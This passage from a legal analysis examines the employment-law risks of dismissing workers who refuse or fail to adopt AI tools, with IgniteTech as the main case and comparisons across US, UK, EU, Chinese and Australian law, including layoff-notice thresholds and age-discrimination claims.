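Employment in nearly every American state is at will, meaning either side can end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a law forbids it. The employer doesn't have to show that the AI works or that the training was adequate. An engineer who refuses to use AI has no claim if fired, whether they simply prefer to write code by hand or have correctly reported that the tool slows them down.

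Canadian law is stricter. In HRD's *Legal risks of firing employees who refuse to adopt AI tools*, Michelle McKinnon, a partner at the law firm Cassels, said of the dismissals at Coinbase, "I do not recommend the Coinbase approach." A Canadian employer must either show just cause, meaning the employee did something egregious, or dismiss without cause, which normally requires notice or pay in place of notice.

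American employers must accommodate an employee's religion unless doing so would substantially burden the business. The Supreme Court made that standard harder for employers to meet in 2023, and lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) advise companies to take requests for exemption from AI seriously. The AR Group's *Can an Employee Request Exemptions From Using AI?* (2026) describes a successful request by Erin Maus, a Unitarian Universalist software engineer in North Carolina, whose employer agreed that Maus could write and review all code by hand. The employer, not a court, granted the exemption, so it sets no legal precedent. A company that had rebuilt every job around AI, as IgniteTech says it did, would have a better argument that an exemption was too great a burden.

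Ethical objections can count as religious if the person holds them as strongly as others hold a traditional faith, but political and economic opinions don't. Some of the people who told Gallup they were ethically opposed to AI might qualify, though probably not those who mainly worry about jobs.

Disability law could matter too. A blind programmer might need a coding tool that works with a screen reader, and someone with dyslexia might need more than 75 minutes for a surprise test. The employer has to consider reasonable adjustments before treating a poor result as evidence of a lack of ability.

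Employees also have some protection when they object together. The National Labor Relations Act protects joint complaints about working conditions, such as a ranking that puts jobs at risk, even where there is no union. It doesn't cover contractors or supervisors. The law firm Stinson warns employers to consider labour law before disciplining staff who act together over AI. A joint complaint that AI writes bad code is less likely to be protected, because it concerns the product rather than working conditions. The right to complain also doesn't normally include a right to stay at work and refuse part of the job.

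### Notice of a mass layoff

The federal WARN Act regulates how much notice employers give, but it doesn't restrict whom they dismiss or why. The regulations, published on eCFR, require employers with at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers, to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. According to the State of Oregon, a mass layoff means that 500 or more people at a site lose their jobs within 30 days, or 50 to 499 people if they make up at least 33% of the workforce.

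Dismissing people in batches doesn't necessarily avoid the rule, because the law adds together smaller groups dismissed within 90 days unless the employer shows that the dismissals had separate causes. Suppose an office of 120 people loses 30 in January and 30 in March. Neither group reaches 50, but together they make 60, half of the workforce, so the employer owed them notice.

Slower departures can stay below the threshold. The smallest workforce that fits IgniteTech's statements is about 250 people, of whom 200 left. If those 200 left evenly over a year, about 49 would have gone in any 90 days, and the threshold for a workforce of 250 would be 83. A large group leaving after AI Mondays could have reached it, but only if enough of them were American employees at one site. Resignations and dismissals for cause don't count. The Act also defines a mass layoff as a reduction in force, so a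 company that refilled every post could argue that it had made none.

Remote work makes the count harder. The law firm DLA Piper points out that the test applies to a single site, not the whole company. Federal rules assign people who work away from a regular site to the place they report to or get their work from, which could put IgniteTech's American staff in Austin. If each home counted as its own site instead, a remote company would never reach 50. Courts are still working out how to treat remote staff, according to another law firm, Mintz.

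States can set stricter rules. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, counts at least 18 states with their own versions of the Act. New York requires 90 days' notice for layoffs of 25 or more people if they make up at least 33% of the staff at a site.

### Fair dismissal in Britain

The *Employment Rights Act 1996* requires an employer to show its main reason for a dismissal. Permitted reasons include conduct and capability, which covers skill and aptitude. A tribunal then decides whether the employer, given its size and resources, acted reasonably in treating that reason as sufficient.

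Openly refusing to use AI is a conduct issue. Acas' *Types of dismissal* lists refusing a supervisor's reasonable orders as an example of serious insubordination. An order to attend paid training on Mondays is almost certainly reasonable, but an order to paste customers' confidential data into a public chatbot is not. Even when the order is reasonable, the employer has to investigate and hear the employee's side before dismissing them.

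If an employee tries to use AI and fails, the legal issue is capability. The government's guide *Reasons you can be dismissed* gives the example of someone who can't keep up with a new computer system, but says the employer should first warn them and give them a chance to improve, for example through training. Acas adds that the employer needs evidence of poor performance and should look for other duties or another role. IgniteTech's training would help its case, though Vaughan's admission that the company set assignments before teaching the basics would help the employee.

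A principled objection to using AI might one day count as a protected belief in Britain, but no tribunal has decided the question, according to Cintra's *The AI Conscientious Objector*. The belief would have to be genuine, serious, about a substantial part of life and worthy of respect in a democratic society.

Most employees need two years' service before they can claim ordinary unfair dismissal. This requirement falls to six months on 1 January 2027, when the cap on compensation also ends, according to the government's *Unfair dismissal rights*. Someone hired in July 2026 will therefore gain protection in January 2027 instead of July 2028. Protection against discrimination already starts on the first day.

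### Consulting staff before collective redundancies

British employers must consult employees' representatives when they propose at least 20 redundancies at one establishment within 90 days. Since 6 April 2026, failing to do so can cost them up to 180 days' pay for each employee, twice the earlier maximum, according to the government's *Collective Redundancy*.

Under the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, these duties apply only to dismissals for reasons "not related to the individual concerned", but the Act presumes that a dismissal is of this kind unless the employer proves otherwise. Refusing to attend training clearly relates to the individual, but it is less clear whether the reason does when a company turns finance jobs into AI specialist jobs and recruits new people for them. An employee could argue that their old job no longer existed, since Acas says redundancy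 can arise when an employer changes the types of roles it needs.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Micro Focus Limited v James Mildenhall* (2025) shows how such cases can depend on procedure. Micro Focus, an IT company, merged two teams and chose the other team's manager to lead the combined team before consulting Mildenhall. The judge upheld the finding that his dismissal was unfair. The lower tribunal had estimated that a fair process would have given him a 65% chance of keeping a job there.

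But the judge overturned the finding on collective consultation. Only people employed by the same company count towards the threshold of 20, even if a group runs its companies as one, so redundancies spread across several ESW companies might not be counted together. The count also depends on how many dismissals the employer was planning, not how many it eventually made. The judge nevertheless told tribunals to watch for employers that deliberately split dismissals into batches.

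The British government is considering an additional redundancy threshold that would apply across a whole organisation. *Make Work Pay*, its consultation paper, suggests either a fixed number between 250 and 1,000 redundancies or a scale based on the number of employees. IgniteTech, whose few hundred workers are spread around the world, would probably not reach even the lowest fixed figure.

European Union countries set their own rules on whether refusing to use AI justifies dismissal, but EU law requires employers to consult over collective redundancies. The directive quoted by the Employment Appeal Tribunal lets each country choose between two thresholds. The first is 20 dismissals in 90 days. The second covers 30 days and depends on the size of the workplace: 10 dismissals if it has 21 to 99 workers, 10% of staff if it has 100 to 299, and 30 dismissals if it has 300 or more.

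The employer must consult in good time, discuss ways to avoid the dismissals and notify the authorities. These duties apply to a local company even if its parent made the decision in Austin. As in Britain, they cover only dismissals for reasons unrelated to the individual.

The EU's top court took a stricter view of dismissals made in batches in a 2020 case about a Spanish company, Marclean. Suppose a company dismisses 12 people on 1 March and 10 more on 15 May. Under the 90-day test, someone dismissed in March can count the later ten, for a total of 22. In Britain, that person would have to show that the company was already planning the second batch.

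### When AI replaces the job

Fortune (2026) reported that a court in Hangzhou, China, had ruled against a technology company that automated a man's job with AI, offered him a demotion and dismissed him when he refused it. The court found that the company was neither downsizing nor in difficulty, and that continuing his contract was not impossible. The case did not concern a refusal to use AI.

The worker in that case had refused a worse job, not the use of AI, so the ruling gives little protection to someone whose job still exists but who won't use the new tools. China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer dismiss a person who can't do the job, but only if they still can't after training or a move to another post.

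Automation can also lead to unfair dismissal in Australia. Information Age's *Worker on $155k wins unfair dismissal over AI* (2026) reports a successful claim by a man whose employer had already decided to dismiss him. As in Mildenhall's case, that decision seems to have left little to consult about.

### Applying the rules to IgniteTech's departures

Vaughan's three rounds of departures would raise different problems if the people had been employees:

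| Reason for leaving | United States | Britain | Collective consultation in Britain or the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Usually lawful, unless religion, disability or joint action protects the employee | Conduct, if the order was reasonable | Unlikely to apply |
| Little effort | Usually lawful | Conduct or capability, with warnings and evidence | Unlikely to apply |
| Low rank despite effort | Usually lawful, but most open to a discrimination claim | Capability, if the person fell below a fair standard after help | Could apply if the real reason was a change in the jobs |

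In Britain, a low ranking would be the hardest reason for dismissal to defend, because someone can rank last, or be less good than an available applicant, and still be able to do the job. Missing a fixed standard would be a much easier reason to defend, if the employer had given people time and help to reach it.

### An age claim over the ranking

American law protects employees aged 40 and over from age discrimination. A worker could argue that the company marked them down because of their age, but they would have to prove that they would have kept their job if they had been younger. They might do this by citing managers' remarks or by comparing their score with that of a younger colleague who did similar work.

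Or the worker could argue that a neutral ranking hit older workers harder. Suppose a company has 50 employees over 40 and 50 under, and loses 45 of the older group and 35 of the younger. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40. The worker would still have to show that the ranking caused it, rather than resignations or differences between jobs. The company could then defend itself by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

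Skill with a tool that the job requires could well be such a factor. A scored test would be easier to defend than self-assessments or a manager's sense of who believes in AI. Vaughan's complaint about the engineer who had worked on the code for 15 years is weak evidence of age bias, because American courts distinguish length of service from age. IgniteTech has not published its employees' ages, so outsiders can't tell whether older staff were more likely to leave.

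Evidence of how an employer chose whom to dismiss is difficult to get, as a case against Meta shows. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* describes a suit by 26 current and former workers over a layoff of about 8,000 people. They allege that Meta used AI to choose whom to dismiss, and that it targeted people who had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. Meta told Gizmodo that people, not AI, made the decisions. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is ...* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the judge, William Orrick, declined to block the dismissals because the workers "were not in the rooms where it happened". Manatt notes that the judge left open the possibility of a later order if the workers produced evidence about how Meta chose.

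IgniteTech's former staff would have an advantage because Vaughan has said publicly that the company ranked them, but they would still need the scores. When American employers offer a group of workers severance in return for giving up age-discrimination claims, they must disclose the job titles and ages of those they selected and those they kept. It is not known whether IgniteTech made such an offer.

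### Claims against IgniteTech

Web searches found no lawsuit or tribunal claim over the departures at IgniteTech or Khoros. The closest result was Strauss Borrelli's appeal for clients. The searches did not cover court records, or claims against ESW, Crossover or Trilogy, so there could be a case that the press did not report.

They would also miss private arbitration, which is confidential. Most American workers have signed agreements to settle disputes that way, according to BNN Bloomberg. It is not known whether IgniteTech's contracts included such a clause. New claims over the 2023 and 2024 departures are unlikely, because employees normally had three months to bring an unfair dismissal claim in Britain and at most 300 days to file a federal discrimination complaint in the United States.
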